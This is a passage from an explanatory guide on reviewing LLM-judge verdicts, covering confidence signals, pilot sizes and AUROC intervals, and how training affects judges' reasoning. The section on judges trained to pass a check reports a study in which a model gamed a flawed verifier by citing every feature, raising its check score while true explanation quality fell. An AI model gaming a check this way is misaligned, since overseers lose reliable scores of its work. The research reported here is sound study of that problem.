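| Is a verdict probability available? | Use it to choose what to review, after checking its direction | Ask the judge to state its confidence, or score the text |
| Are there labelled verdicts from this task? | Fit a score and measure what the text adds | Use signals that need no fitting, and label a pilot sample |
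| Did anyone train the judge to do well on this text signal? | Use a different check | The signal may still work |

Checkable claims come first because checking them gives evidence about the work itself. Changing the judge's output format to get such claims can be worthwhile. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of image judges. One group explained errors in words, which another model compared with a reference. The other drew a box around each error, and a simple rule measured its overlap with the correct box. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the rule took about a thousandth of the time and avoided using a second model that the judge could fool.

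Whether a verdict is a pass or a fail matters because a pass often contains nothing to check. In the format Kong and colleagues used for proofs, a pass is an empty list of errors, so reviewing only reported errors would never catch a false acceptance.

Verdict probabilities are often unavailable. According to Qi and colleagues, no version of Claude provided token probabilities as of March 2026. A strong model's stated confidence can be a good substitute. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 had to state its probabilities, which predicted its errors with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.91 on three benchmarks.

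Working out how much a flag should change the odds requires labels, because it depends on how often the flag appears with right and wrong verdicts. The multipliers of 3 and 0.5 are for an invented signal, and those for a real one may be close to 1.

### Judges trained to pass a check

A signal in the written reasoning can stop working once training rewards or penalises it. If training penalised hedging, for instance, the hedges would probably disappear whether or not the verdicts improved.

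*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this effect in a setting where a program could calculate exactly which reasons were correct. A small model cited features, such as the user's role, to explain why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request. One flawed check verified only that the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature would always pass.

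After training against this check, the model scored 0.94 out of 1 on it, but the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact check raised the true quality to 0.87. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision.

The damage was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models. True quality was 0.02 to 0.10 lower than with exact training, compared with 0.22 lower in the original experiment. Training against a language model's reading of the explanations did no measurable harm, but they tried this only once. The evidence about judges is also indirect, because the model was explaining fixed rules rather than assessing work.

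Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a check before using it to train a model. The flawed check ranked the worse explanation higher in about a fifth of pairs whose quality was already known. They also recommend penalising irrelevant reasons. Sun and colleagues' coverage score has a related safeguard. It credits a general remark for at most one issue and gives less credit to unsupported claims.

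Reasons can also get worse when training ignores them, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments on rationale consistency. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone. Its accuracy on one benchmark rose from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but among its correct verdicts, the share whose reasons missed the point of a reference explanation also rose, from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. When they rewarded good reasons as well, accuracy reached 76.3 per cent and that share fell to 29.2 per cent. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts alone showed no such rise on that benchmark.

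One model checked the reasons during training and a different one measured the result, which makes this improvement more convincing. Kong and colleagues used the same checking prompt for both, so some of the measured improvement in reasons could come from learning to satisfy that prompt.

The reasons matter particularly when a judge will be used to train other models. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with accuracies of 74.1 and 74.7 per cent. The first gave poor reasons for 40 per cent of its correct verdicts, and the second for 59 per cent. A model trained with the first judge kept improving, while one trained with the second got worse.

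### How large a pilot to run

A pilot needs enough wrong verdicts, because they are usually scarcer than right ones. For a yes-or-no flag, let f be the share of wrong verdicts it flags and g the share of right verdicts it leaves alone. With W wrong verdicts and R right ones, the 95 per cent interval for its AUROC is roughly

(f + g) / 2 ± 0.98 × √( f(1 − f) / W + g(1 − g) / R ).

The next table applies this to the running example, where the AUROC is 0.70. The last column is for a graded score with the same AUROC, using a standard approximation that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982:

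| Wrong verdicts | Right verdicts | Interval for the flag | Interval for a graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | ± 0.11 | ± 0.13 |
| 50 | 150 | ± 0.08 | ± 0.09 |
| 100 | 300 | ± 0.05 | ± 0.06 |
| 200 | 600 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.04 |

Fifty errors are enough to show that a signal with an AUROC of 0.70 is better than chance. Choosing between two similar signals takes well over a hundred errors, and so does measuring a signal separately on passes and fails. A judge that is wrong 5 per cent of the time makes about 50 errors in 1,000 works, and a more accurate judge needs a larger pilot to produce as many.

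Deciding whether to review unflagged verdicts may take more labels than estimating the AUROC. In a pilot with 50 errors among 200 verdicts, about 14 per cent of the unflagged verdicts would be wrong, give or take 6 points. If the threshold for review is a 10 per cent error rate, that pilot is too small to show whether they should be reviewed.

A cautious rule helps when labels are few. Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing Jev's threshold from about 100 labelled items, both meant to keep accuracy within two points of GPT-6's. When they relied on the measured loss of accuracy, the actual loss exceeded two points about 45 per cent of the time. Requiring the pessimistic end of the confidence interval to stay within two points cut that to about 5 per cent. On two new sets of problems, the cautious rule sent 74 per cent of pairs to GPT-6 and matched its accuracy, but saved only a quarter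 of the fee.

A team has to repeat the pilot when it changes the judge model, because the same threshold can work very differently. On JudgeBench, 12 per cent of Jev's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, compared with 25 per cent of GPT-6's and 68 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A team that switched from Jev to Gemini and kept a threshold of 0.9 would go from missing about one error in eight to missing about two in three. Prompts can also work less well on a different model. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that confidence prompts tested on recent commercial models significantly lowered the balanced accuracy of models from before 2025.

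Repeating the pilot with a new judge takes much less effort than the first run, because the human labels describe the works being judged and can be reused. The team can run the new judge on the same works and recalculate its error rates, the flag's multipliers and the threshold. A change in the system being judged takes more effort, since people must label its new output.
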